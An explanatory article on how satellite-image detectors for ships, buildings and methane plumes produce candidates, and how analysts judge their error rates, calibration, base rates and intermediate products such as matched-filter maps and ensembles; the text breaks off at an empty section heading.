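# How analysts interpret and verify automated detections in satellite imagery

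## How a satellite image becomes a list of candidate detections

Automated detection uses trained software to find a given kind of object, event or change in satellite imagery, such as ships in a harbour, aircraft on an apron, damaged buildings, plumes of gas or traces of buried ruins. It exists because satellites deliver far more imagery than people can look through. Google's *Open Buildings*, a free dataset of building outlines, contains 1.8 billion detections from 58 million square kilometres of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. MARS-S2L, a United Nations model, searches about 50,000 images a month for methane leaks (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*).

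A detector is a trained model that marks where in an image it finds what it was trained to find. Each mark is only a candidate until somebody checks it. Here, "operator" means anyone who works with the detector's output, and "analyst" means an operator trained in reading imagery. Operators have to decide how far to believe a candidate, which depends partly on what happened to the image before the candidate appeared on screen.

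*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship detector trained on 68 scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts from the satellite company Maxar. Each pixel covers 30 to 70 cm of ground. The average scene has 290 million pixels and 349 vessels, which would be tedious to find by eye.

### Correction and georeferencing

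Raw satellite data must be corrected before it can be used as a map. The Maxar scenes reached Goudemant and colleagues already corrected, so the steps are easier to see in Sentinel-2, the European Space Agency's (ESA) public imaging satellites. ESA's *Products and Algorithms* page lists the steps as levels. Level-0 is compressed raw data. Level-1A is the same data unpacked, with the spectral bands (the separate colour and infrared channels) roughly aligned. For Level-1B, ESA corrects the brightness values and refines its model of the camera's position using ground control points, which are landmarks with known coordinates. Level-1C is the first product that ordinary users receive. Processing to this level uses an elevation model to project the image into map geometry, according to the data centre EODC, because hills otherwise shift pixels sideways in any view that isn't straight down. For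 a further product, described on its *Level-2* page, ESA removes the estimated effect of the atmosphere and adds cloud and snow probabilities.

Each correction leaves some error behind. ESA switched to a better elevation model in March 2021, which improved positions most in mountains, so mountain imagery from the older processing is further from its true position. Elevation models also don't help with tall buildings. Google trained its model to outline roofs, and a tower's roof shifts in the image with the satellite's viewing angle, so the outline can land beside the building. An outline next to a building may therefore be a correct detection in the wrong place.

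The pixel values change too. Goudemant and colleagues converted each scene from 16 bits to 8 by stretching the range between its 2nd and 98th percentiles of brightness. The stretch is different for every scene, so the same grey hull can be darker in the network's input in one harbour than in another.

### Tiles and their edges

A network can't take in 290 million pixels at once, so the software cuts the scene into tiles, here 1,024 pixels on a side and about 327 to a scene. It places the cuts without regard to what is in the picture, and in the harbour test set they ran through 53 of 1,596 vessels, about one in thirty. *Where Can I Park?* (2025), which looks for disabled parking spaces in aerial photographs, explains that the detector can find a divided object twice, once or not at all. In a divided parking space, the painted symbol may fall in one tile and the access aisle in the next.

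Labelling is also less accurate for objects that lie near a tile's edge without crossing it. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (Huang, Reichman and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can give the same pixel a different label depending on where the pixel falls in the tile. One cause is padding. A convolutional network computes each value from a small neighbourhood of pixels, and at the tile's border, where part of that neighbourhood is missing, many networks fill the gap with zeros. The effect of the zeros spreads inward with each layer, so after two layers with 3×3 neighbourhoods, only the central pixel of a 5×5 input is unaffected. Huang and colleagues ran the same network with and without padding on aerial photographs of buildings, and padding raised the labelling error at the edges by as much as 35%.

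The usual remedy is to overlap the tiles, so that an object on one tile's border lies further inside the next. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) describes tiles of 416 pixels with a 15% overlap, which is about 62 pixels, or 31 metres at 50 cm per pixel. That is wide enough for a truck but not for a cargo ship, which the grid can still cut in every tile that contains part of it. *Segmentation of arbitrary features in very high resolution remote sensing imagery* (2024) describes another approach, which trims half the overlap from each side of every tile before joining them. This keeps only the part of each tile where the model had the most surrounding imagery to work with.

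### What comes out of the model

For each tile, the ship detector returns a list of boxes, each with a vessel type and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The type is much less reliable than the box. The detector assigned the wrong type to one in seven of the vessels it detected.

Rectangles fit buildings and gas plumes badly, so detectors for them usually score every pixel. Pixels that score above a cut-off form a mask, and the outline of the mask becomes a polygon. In *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) built the first version of Open Buildings this way, by training a U-Net (a common network for labelling pixels) on 1.75 million hand-labelled buildings. When an object crosses a tile boundary, its mask comes back in fragments, as *Remote SAMsing* (2026) notes, and software has to decide which fragments belong together.

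A change detector compares images from two dates. If it outlines the area that differs on the ground, the operator gets a change polygon, which shows that something arrived, left or altered but doesn't necessarily identify it. In *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks*, Savakis, Nagananda and colleagues stop an ordinary object detector halfway, when it has proposed rectangles likely to hold some object but hasn't classified them. They stack the rectangles from each date into a map, take the mean squared difference between the two maps, and treat a small difference as no change. The method was right on 97% of 2,716 image pairs, but these showed simulated aircraft in simulated scenes, half of the pairs contained a change by design, and the detector proposed nothing in the images without planes. A real airfield, with fuel trucks and stairs parked around it, would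 be a harder test.

MARS-S2L produces a still coarser output, a yes or no for the whole image. It takes an image of 200 by 200 pixels, two kilometres on a side, around a known or suspected source and gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a plume. The image counts as an alert if at least 100 connected pixels pass the threshold. The image's score is the highest threshold at which that many connected pixels still pass. (The paper's wording is "minimum threshold", which must be a mistake, since a threshold of zero would always be met.) A score of 0.9 therefore means that at least 100 connected pixels each reached 0.9, not that there is a 90% chance of a leak.

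The 100-pixel threshold is a choice. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues call the effect of changing it minor, which is fair for recall but understates the change in false alarms. Raising the threshold from 25 pixels to 175 at the onshore sites cut the false positive rate by a third, from 9.0% to 6.0%, while the share of plumes found fell from 81% to 77%.

### Thresholds, duplicates and the map

The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, which is 0.30 in the deployed ship detector. A vessel that scores 0.29 therefore looks the same to the operator as empty water. Google likewise discards building detections that score below 0.65 before making the data available for download.

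Overlapping tiles and overlapping guesses leave several boxes on one ship. To remove the extras, the software uses non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. This works only when heavily overlapping boxes mark the same object, which can be false in a crowded lorry park. Upright boxes around two trucks parked side by side at an angle overlap a good deal even though the trucks don't touch, so the software may delete a correct detection. *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019) reports that dividing the shared area by the area of one box, with a limit of 75%, removed repeats and kept neighbouring trucks better than the standard measure, which divides the shared area by the total area the two boxes cover.

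Conversely, a detector can count one ship as two. Goudemant and colleagues suppress duplicates separately for each vessel type, so if the network puts a "tug" box and a "fishing boat" box on the same hull, both boxes remain.

Placing a detection on a map takes two calculations. The first finds its position in the full image. The windowed-network pipeline writes each tile's starting row and column into its file name, so a box at row 20, column 30 of a tile that starts at row 1,370, column 1,180 belongs at row 1,390, column 1,210 of the full image. The second calculation converts pixel positions into map coordinates. A sample record in the *MARS-S2L* documentation from the UN Environment Programme's methane observatory (UNEP IMEO) has 10-metre pixels and an upper-left corner at 575,940 metres east and 3,108,180 metres north in its map grid. The pixel at column 100, row 50 is therefore at 576,940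 metres east and 3,107,680 metres north. Any georeferencing error carries over into these coordinates, even though they are given to the metre. For a plume, the operator also needs to distinguish the polygon, which shows where the gas is, from a separate field that gives the position of the source.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a candidate that does not match a real object, and a miss is a real object that the detector did not mark. Precision is the share of candidates that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector marked.

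In the harbour test, the original network found 1,382 vessels at the 0.30 threshold, missed 267 and raised 236 false alarms. A vessel counts as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the human expert's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Recall is 1,382 out of 1,649, or 84%, and precision is 1,382 out of 1,618, or 85%. The total of 1,649 exceeds 1,596 because a vessel cut by the grid counts once in each tile.

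These percentages apply to one particular mix of images. Goudemant and colleagues kept every tile containing a vessel but only 30% of the empty ones, so about half of the test tiles are empty, compared with roughly three quarters of the tiles in an average whole scene. Every candidate in an empty tile is a false alarm, so precision should be lower than 85% over complete scenes, and lower still on the open sea.

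Measuring a detector's error rate also requires knowing which detections are real, which is difficult for gas. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a model for EMIT, a NASA instrument that records hundreds of narrow spectral bands. The model reported 1,513 plumes in 20,000 images treated as free of emissions. A closer look suggested that 355 of them were probably real, since the official catalogue is cautious and human analysts miss some plumes. The other 1,158 remained unconfirmed. The paper gives their rate as about 0.07 per 120 by 120 km image (dividing 1,158 by 20,000 gives about 0.06) and treats it as an upper limit on false alarms. Counting false alarms per image or per area makes sense for this kind of output because there is no natural count of empty places to divide by.

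### What a confidence score means

The raw outputs of a network have no fixed scale. A common way to turn them into scores is the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw outputs of 2 for "ship" and 0 for "no ship" give a ship score of 0.88. Doubling the outputs to 4 and 0 raises the score to 0.98, even though the image is the same and "ship" had the higher output both times. The scores look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which discusses image classifiers in general, points out that this procedure does not ensure that the scores match how often the model is right. In the paper's example, the scores were too close to 0 and 1.

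A detector is calibrated when they do agree. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under unfamiliar conditions, gives the standard illustration: of the predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, which *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) defines by sorting *N* predictions into *M* bins by score and comparing, in each bin *B*, the average score with the share that were correct:

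$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\right|$$

Suppose 300 candidates score about 0.6 and 180 of them are real, while 100 candidates score about 0.9 and only 70 are real. The first group has no gap between its score and the fraction that are real, and the second has a gap of 0.2. The second group makes up a quarter of the total, so the error, a weighted average of the gaps, is 0.05. All of that error comes from the high-scoring candidates, which an operator is least likely to check again. The measure covers only candidates, so it doesn't account for missed ships, which have no score.

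Calibration holds for the conditions in which somebody measured it. A network learns which pixel patterns went with buildings or ships in its training images, but different soil, snow, sunlight or optics change those patterns and introduce new lookalikes. Google's model sometimes marks rocks, glaciers and vegetation as buildings, and it struggles in deserts where houses are made of the same material as the ground. Google therefore publishes separate thresholds for each large cell of a worldwide grid. The row for one Indonesian cell, quoted in the OpenStreetMap forum thread *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, lists thresholds of 0.651 for an estimated 80% precision, 0.714 for 85% and 0.752 for 90%. The same threshold can give higher or lower precision elsewhere. The 90% applies to all detections above 0.752 taken together, so a detection that scores exactly 0.752 is probably less than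 90% likely to be a building.

Seasonal changes on the ground can affect detection because MARS-S2L compares each new image with an earlier cloud-free one, and a surface that has changed in between can look like methane. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues list snow and frequent surface changes among the conditions that hinder detection, but they give no error rates by season, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also report that, in tests with deliberate methane releases, the model did slightly worse on images from the Landsat satellites, which have coarser pixels and made up less of the training data.

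Adapting a detector to different hardware can also change which objects it reports. Goudemant and colleagues converted their ship detector to 8-bit arithmetic so that it could run on satellite hardware. The converted version gave lower scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found. With the same images, training and 0.30 threshold, recall dropped from 84% to 76%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 brought recall back up to 83%.

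Moving a threshold works in that case because labelled images were available to measure the loss. A new region may have no labelled images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that tuned thresholds on familiar data and then changed the conditions, though they used road scenes rather than satellite images. In one study, most of the detector's errors were misses. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the boxes still got worse. Neither method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. The remedy is to label a sample from the new region, as Google did for its cells.

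### Why most alerts can be false when the error rate is 8%

MARS-S2L has the best-documented error rates of the systems here. At 697 sites not used in training, it flagged 78% of the images with a plume and 8% of the images without one. Because there are so many plume-free images, far more than 8% of its alerts are false.

Take 10,000 images and assume that 2% of them contain a plume.

- 200 images have a plume, and the model flags 78% of them: 156 true alerts and 44 misses.
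- 9,800 images have none, and the model flags 8% of them: 784 false alerts.

Of 940 alerts, 156 are real, which is about 17%. Now assume that 20% of the images contain a plume. The same model gives 1,560 true alerts and 640 false ones, and about 71% are real. In symbols, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and share of images with a plume *π* (the base rate):

$$precision = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

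The absence of an alert is also less reliable in the second case, where 440 of the 7,800 unflagged images contain a plume (more than one in 20), compared with 44 of 9,060 (about one in 200) in the first.

The assumed 2% is close to the rate at the sites not used in training, where 227 of 15,655 images, about 1.5%, contained plumes. Measured precision there was 13%. At the sites used in training, plumes were about four times as common and precision was 41%. An analyst working through the alerts would therefore find about seven in eight false at the first group of sites and three in five false at the second. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe performance at the two groups as nearly identical, which is true of recall and false positive rate but not of precision.

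Their regional figures also show, without any assumptions, that an operator can't predict the share of real alerts from the false positive rate alone. Turkmenistan and Egypt have almost the same false positive rate, 8.1% and 8.3%, yet half of the alerts in Turkmenistan are real and only 12% of those in Egypt. Syria has the highest false positive rate of the twelve regions, 15%, but also the highest precision, 51%, because so many of the Syrian images contain plumes.

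These rates come from places where people already had reason to suspect emissions. To test the model elsewhere, the UN team ran it on 10,434 ordinary scenes from around the world, assumed that none contained methane, and got false alarms on 9.4%. In a scan of the whole planet, nearly every alert would be false. UNEP IMEO warns users of its code that any positive output needs validation, and *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) reports that related models in daily use also produce false detections, which analysts delete.

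### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold removes real objects as well as false alarms. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues report the rates for three settings over their full test set of 43,529 images. The last four columns of the table apply those rates to the 10,000 images, of which 2% contain plumes.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed plumes | Share of alerts that are real |
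|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 79% | 7.7% | 158 | 758 | 42 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 2.8% | 138 | 272 | 62 | 34% |
| 0.98 | 58% | 1.2% | 117 | 114 | 83 | 51% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.98 removes 644 false alerts but also 41 real plumes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed leak matters compared with an hour of an analyst's time, which accuracy figures don't measure. Again, the scores can't be read as probabilities, since about half of the alerts scoring 0.98 or more would be false.

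*Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026), which covers another methane satellite, offers a sensitive setting for screening and a stricter one for regulatory reports. The sensitive setting kept 21 of 22 reference plumes with 8 false positives, and it suits screening because people will check every candidate. The stricter setting misses more plumes, but it suits regulatory reports because every published detection has to withstand scrutiny. The test was very small, and some of the apparent false positives were real gas missing from the reference labels, but the reason for having two settings doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

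Goudemant and colleagues reason the same way about a satellite that must choose which images to send down. A false alarm wastes some transmission, but the image of a missed vessel may never reach the ground, so they lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10. If the satellite sends only small crops around its detections, this reduces the share of vessels lost from 24% to 17%. If it sends every tile with at least one detection, it loses only 2%, because a missed boat in a crowded harbour usually has a detected neighbour. The whole-tile method would lose about as many lone ships at sea as the crops do, because those ships have no neighbours.

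A score can be useful without being a probability. If real objects tend to score higher than false ones, analysts can use just the order of the scores to decide which images to check first. When the UN test images were sorted by MARS-S2L's score, an analyst could find the first 500 plumes by going through about 1/22 as many images as an unsorted search would take.

### Three questions for a display

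An alert might appear on an operator's screen as an outline and a score of 0.93 over the satellite image. The operator might want to learn three things from it.

Analysts can check whether a detected object is there using evidence about the ground, such as the pixels themselves, another spectral band, an image from another date, or a map of known pipelines.

*What made the model mark it?* This question is about which parts of the input affected the model's output. The answer can be complete and correct even when the detection is a false alarm. For example, the model may have responded to a bright patch of salt.

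To estimate how often the system is wrong, analysts need a count of checked cases from a similar region, sensor and threshold. They cannot get this from a single image, however closely they study it.

Without calibration, the operator can't use the 0.93 to answer any of these questions. Calibration on local data shows how often candidates with that score turn out to be real, but it gives no information about the plumes the model missed.

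## Intermediate products the operator can inspect

An intermediate product is anything the software computes between the raw image and the final detection, with its outline and score. Some systems let operators inspect these products. The table groups the common ones by the stage that produces them.

| Product | Place in the pipeline | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-enhancement map | Before the network | Where the light looks as if it passed through extra gas | Whether the ground caused the resemblance |
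| Difference image | Before the network | Where brightness changed between two dates | What changed |
| Region proposals | Inside the network | Rectangles that might hold an object | Why the detector kept or dropped each one |
| Activation map | Inside the network | Which places or images produce similar internal values | What those values stand for |
| Per-pixel probabilities | Output | How high each pixel scored, including those below the threshold | What raised the score |
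| Ensemble disagreement | Output | Where several trained copies of a network differ | Mistakes that all the copies make |
| Uncertainty map | Output | Where the model's own estimate is unstable | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |

Operators can easily mistake these products for explanation heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of the image influenced the output. An operator who sees a bright streak under a methane alert will probably conclude that the model marked the plume because of the streak. That conclusion may be wrong if the model also received other inputs.

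### The matched filter

Methane is invisible in an ordinary photograph, but it absorbs infrared light, weakly at wavelengths of 1,650 to 1,700 nanometres and more strongly at 2,100 to 2,440. NASA's EMIT instrument records 285 spectral bands for every pixel, too many to inspect individually. A matched filter reduces them to one number per pixel, an estimate of how much more methane the light passed through than is normal for the scene.

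Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, describe the filter as a noise-whitened dot product between each pixel's spectrum, minus the average, and the absorption signature of the gas. The usual formula is

$$\hat{\alpha}(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}{t^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}$$

Here *x* is the pixel's spectrum and *μ* is the average spectrum of the background. The signature *t* is the change one extra unit of gas would make to the spectrum. Růžička and colleagues obtain it by simulating the light with and without the gas. A dot product multiplies two spectra band by band and adds up the results, so it is large when the pixel differs from the average in the way gas would cause. The matrix *Σ* describes how much each band varies across the scene and which bands vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, the whitening step, gives less weight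 to variation that is common in the scene. The denominator converts the result into units of gas.

A two-band example shows why the whitening matters. Suppose each unit of methane darkens band 1 by one unit and doesn't affect band 2. Suppose also that the two bands vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, because a surface that is bright in one is usually bright in the other. The formula then reduces to 0.9 times band 2's difference from its average, minus band 1's difference from its average. A dark road two units below average in both bands scores 0.2, while a plume two units below average only in band 1 scores 2. Without the whitening, both would score 2. But a mineral that absorbs light only in band 1 scores 2 with or without whitening, so the filter can't distinguish it from methane.

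Real scenes contain many such lookalikes. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* lists roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes, and its example maps show recognisable rivers and ridges. The filter can also miss gas over dark surfaces, which reflect less light for the gas to absorb. It reduces the whole spectrum to one number, so the map lacks the spectral detail that Růžička and colleagues later use to test each candidate.

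The number is in parts per million times metres because the instrument measures all the extra gas along the light's path. A value of 1,000 could mean 1,000 extra parts per million in a layer one metre deep, or one extra part per million through a kilometre of air.

*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* tested how well the map detects plumes without a network. The test marked every patch above 500 on 200 full EMIT scenes and removed the isolated specks. This produced 79,273 false alarms, or about 400 per scene. It also found 225 of the 311 known plumes, slightly more than the 207 found by the UN team's deployed networks, but some of the many patches probably overlapped a plume by chance.

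The filter has several versions, and in the team's tests the choice of filter mattered more than the choice of network. The network's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here for individual pixels) was 44 out of 100 with a version called Mag1c, 54 with the standard filter, and 63 with a wide-window filter. The wide-window filter uses many bands outside the methane range to estimate the background better. Eight network designs that all used the wide-window map scored between 61 and 64.

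Part of the wide-window filter's lead may come from how the labels were made. Analysts drew the reference outlines mainly from filter maps, and the wide-window map was their default. They could compare doubtful plumes with images from other dates, so the labels don't depend on that map alone. Still, a network given the same map as the analysts has an advantage in matching their outlines, and both can mistake something that looks like a plume on that map for a real one.

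### When an input map limits the model's possible reasons

Suppose the filter map has a bright streak beside a gas compressor station, and the network has outlined the streak. The operator has some evidence that methane is there and knows that the network received the streak as input. Brightness alone can't be why the network marked the streak, because it leaves most bright patches unmarked. In training, the team gave pixels with high filter values up to ten times the weight of others so that the network would learn to separate plumes from lookalikes, but the map doesn't show how the network distinguishes them.

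The deployed methane network also receives three visible colour bands, so it could have responded partly to the compressor station. The station would be small at 60 metres per pixel, but roads and cleared ground around it might also be visible. A network that relies on visible infrastructure could give a low score to a leak from a buried pipeline in open desert. The network could have learned this reliance from its training images, which *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* acknowledges come disproportionately from places with methane-emitting infrastructure.

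The same team left latitude and longitude out of the deployed network to avoid a related risk, that it might memorise where earlier leaks had been. Adding them to a network that already had wind data had cut false alarms on the 200 scenes from 5,644 to 2,403, but it had also cut the number of plumes found from 220 to 191. The team kept the colour bands, which may well help the network reject false detections, such as a streak in the filter map that runs exactly along a visible road. However, the operator cannot tell from the filter map whether the network used colour to reject roads or to recognise gas facilities.

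Růžička and colleagues wanted to find ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, but there were too few known plumes of these gases to train on. They therefore trained networks on methane plumes and applied them to filter maps of the other gases, where plumes look much the same. They gave the networks only the filter map, without colour bands, because colour might have carried information specific to one gas. When one of these networks marks a plume over a fertiliser plant, the detection must therefore be based on something in the filter map, not on the plant's colour.

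Both gas and the ground affect the filter map, so a network that reads only this map could still respond to the shape of a river or a quarry. Many of the nitrogen dioxide lookalikes that Růžička and colleagues found lay over water bodies, river deltas and oxbow lakes, possibly because of algae. Limestone mines looked like carbon monoxide, probably because calcium carbonate absorbs light at similar wavelengths. The operator can rule out a feature of the scene as the cause of a detection only if it left no trace in the map.

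The published results don't show how much the colour bands help or hurt, because the networks with and without colour also used different versions of the filter and looked for different gases. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would keep a scene's filter map, replace its colour bands with those of an empty desert, and check whether the network still flags the candidate.

She, Blake and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on vegetation in *PiCo*, using three foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for others to reuse. They simulated 21,000 satellite images of forests with known amounts of chlorophyll, water and dry matter in the leaves, and learned to estimate these amounts from the models' internal values. They then tested the estimates on simulations of different forests. For the two models that receive infrared bands, the estimates of water and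 dry matter correlated with the true values at 0.67 to 0.82. When the researchers replaced every band except red, green and blue with its average, the correlation fell to about zero for dry matter and to at most 0.18 for water.

Replacing bands with averages gives a model inputs unlike its training data, which could by itself have ruined the estimates. But the third model, which was trained only on colour images, did just as badly on water and dry matter. The estimates of chlorophyll, which absorbs visible red light, lost much less accuracy in all three models.

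These results support the argument about restricted inputs, but taking away an input only stops the model from using it directly, and the remaining inputs may contain indirect clues. In the simulations, colour gave little hint of dryness because the leaf properties varied independently and the leaves contained no brown pigment. Real leaves often turn brown as they dry, and a model limited to colour could use that. She and her colleagues also tested the models on field measurements from 1,390 Australian sites. As they expected from the simulations, limiting the models to colour worsened the estimates of dry vegetation and bare ground more than those of green vegetation.

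The operator can also inspect a difference image, which the software makes by subtracting an earlier image from a later one. A bright patch could be a new building, melted snow or a slight misalignment between the two images. If the network also receives the original images, the operator can't tell from the difference image whether the network relied on it or on the originals.

### Looking inside the network

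Some detectors propose many more rectangles than operators normally see. If a display also showed the rejected ones, an operator might find a ship that scored just below the threshold, but not a ship for which the detector never proposed a rectangle. The rejected rectangles also wouldn't show why a ship scored low.

Activations, the values that a network computes in its inner layers, are harder to display because there are so many. In *Interpreting Black-Box Semantic Segmentation Models in Remote Sensing Applications*, Janik, Sankaran and Ortiz (2019) displayed activations from a U-Net that outlines buildings in aerial photographs. For each piece of a photograph, they took the activations of the 512 neurons in the network's narrowest layer and reduced them to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Each piece is a dot on a chart,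 and pieces with similar activations lie close together. When the user selects dots, the chart shows the network's outlines for those pieces next to the correct ones.

Janik and colleagues then sorted the pieces into 14 groups and found car parks and cemeteries in the same one, probably because both contain rows of rectangles. This is a useful hint about where to look for errors, but it doesn't show that the network mistakes car parks or cemeteries for buildings. The output also depends on more than the narrowest layer, because a U-Net passes fine detail around that layer through shortcut connections.

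The chart's coloured background is easy to misread. It shows an estimate of how well the network's outlines overlap the correct ones, and the region that holds mostly undeveloped land is red, which means a score of zero. The overlap is undefined when there are no buildings and the network marks none, but Janik and colleagues counted such cases as zero. The network therefore appears to perform worst where it has correctly marked no buildings. They explain this in the paper, but an operator who sees only the chart wouldn't know. They intended the tool for people such as crisis-response teams but report no test with users.

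### Reading the features of foundation models

Foundation models for satellite imagery usually turn each pixel or small area into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use to map crops or forests. Google's AlphaEarth produces 64 numbers a year for each 10-metre pixel, and another model, Tessera, produces 128. The numbers come without labels, so an operator who opened them as map layers would see patterns but wouldn't know what they meant.

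Several projects have tried to interpret the numbers in embeddings. *NeurEO* (2026) analyses them as neuroscientists analyse recordings from nerve cells, and finds clusters of correlated features. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports consistent relationships between AlphaEarth's numbers and types of land cover. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) covers models that turn coordinates into embeddings, and explains why interpretation matters. A poverty map built on embeddings, for example, may depend on roads and other infrastructure easily seen from above rather than on anything more closely connected to poverty.

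Correlations can't settle that question, because a number may rise and fall with the amount of cropland without affecting a particular prediction. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which is about image models in general, sets a stricter standard. People should be able to understand an explanation, test it in a controlled experiment, and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely.

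Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how easily a feature can look meaningful. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a mixture of a few features, here about 16 out of 1,024, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing, such as water. Benson and colleagues compared the features with published maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 concepts. A typical number in the original AlphaEarth embedding tracked 12 of the 20 concepts, while 88% of the new features tracked at most one.

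Only 8% of the features tracked exactly one concept, and 80% tracked none. Benson and colleagues then replaced the learned list of features with a random one and trained only the part of the network that chooses among them. Of the random features, 89% tracked at most one concept, compared with 88% of the learned ones. Because a feature is zero wherever it is inactive, it has to be active on at least 30% of a concept's pixels to count as tracking that concept. Only 16 of the 1,024 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on 1.6% of all pixels, and most will track nothing regardless of what they have learned.

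Learning did make the rewritten embeddings more accurate. The learned features left 2.7% of the variation in AlphaEarth's embeddings unexplained, compared with 22% for the random ones. But an operator can't take a low count of concepts as evidence that a feature means anything.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether the sparse features could warn operators when a model is working on data unlike its training data. They trained models to predict forest canopy height, tested them on 88 sets of pixels increasingly unlike the training data, and checked whether the most unfamiliar pixels had the largest errors. Measuring unfamiliarity with the sparse features instead of the original embedding ranked the errors better in 77 of the 88 sets for AlphaEarth and 75 for Tessera. The sparse features didn't help when the models predicted elevation, and even for canopy height, random features helped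 as much as learned ones on AlphaEarth. Benson and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for practical use.

She and colleagues come closer to explaining individual predictions. They reduced each embedding to seven physical properties, such as leaf water and canopy height, and trained a second classifier on only those values. This classifier kept 70% to 94% of the original accuracy in identifying forest types and tree species. They could then calculate how much each property contributed to each answer. But these contributions describe the second classifier. If the first one, which uses the whole embedding, is still used, they only approximately explain its predictions.

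### Probabilities, ensembles and uncertainty

The last map before the final outline gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The operator can use it to see what the threshold removed, such as the faint tail of a plume or a second plume just below the cut-off. It can also show how a score arose. For example, a plume might have 20 pixels at 0.95 surrounded by 20 at 0.45. The UN system scores a plume by the highest threshold that still leaves 25 connected pixels, which gives 0.45. Růžička and colleagues use the same methane networks but require only 5 pixels, which gives 0.95. An operator who saw only the scores would think they came from very different plumes.

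The pixel values need calibration as much as the final scores do, because the UN team deliberately made plumes more common in training than they are in full scenes and gave some pixels more weight than others.

The team trained the same network five times from different random starting points, and the deployed map averages the outputs of this ensemble for each scene. The five networks tend to agree on clear plumes and to make different mistakes on terrain that was rare in training, so averaging lowers the value where only one of them is wrong. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* reports that ensembling cut false detections by over 74% on the 200 full EMIT scenes, 105 of which contained known plumes.

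| Networks | Plumes found, of 311 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 2023 design (colour and Mag1c filter) | 137 | 5,789 |
| One network, colour and wide-window filter | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks averaged, colour and wide-window filter | 207 | 1,501 |

The 74% drop in false alarms, from 5,789 to 1,501, combines the effects of a better filter and ensembling. Ensembling alone removed a little over half of the false alarms, a large gain for such a simple method. Among networks with the same filter, averaging cut false alarms from 3,565 to 1,501, or 58%, and lost about six plumes. The team also drew several sets of five from a pool of twelve networks, and these averaged 1,740 false alarms, a cut of 51%. Using more than five networks brought no clear improvement. The 1,501 remaining false alarms outnumber the plumes found by about seven to one.

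Averaging also hides disagreement between the networks. A pixel gets 0.5 whether all five networks output 0.5 or they output 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A map of the standard deviation would separate these cases, showing 0 for the first and about 0.36 for the second. The team suggests that such disagreement could flag unfamiliar terrain automatically, but detections got worse when they tried measures of agreement instead of plain averaging. Showing disagreement to an analyst as a separate layer might still help, but that would need its own test.

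*Uncertainty Exploration* (2023) uses a Bayesian network to measure uncertainty when detecting objects in radar images. The network has a range of plausible values for each internal weight, instead of the usual single fixed value, so it produces a range of answers. It gives separate uncertainties for what an object is and where it is, so an operator could see that the uncertainty is low for a target's type but high for its edges. The paper also maps the parts of the image that cause the uncertainty, and predicts that this will help people understand the detector's decisions. That is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a finding from tests with users.

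Low uncertainty is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the five methane networks were trained on the same labels and use the same filter map as input. If a solar farm looks like methane on that map, all five can give it similarly high scores, and the analyst then needs evidence that the networks didn't use.

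## How analysts check a candidate against other evidence

Analysts who doubt a candidate usually examine the image first. They identify objects using seven standard cues: shape, size, shadow, texture, pattern, surroundings and change over time. One cue is rarely enough to identify an object, because many things share a shape or a size, but few wrong identifications fit all seven.

### Reading the picture

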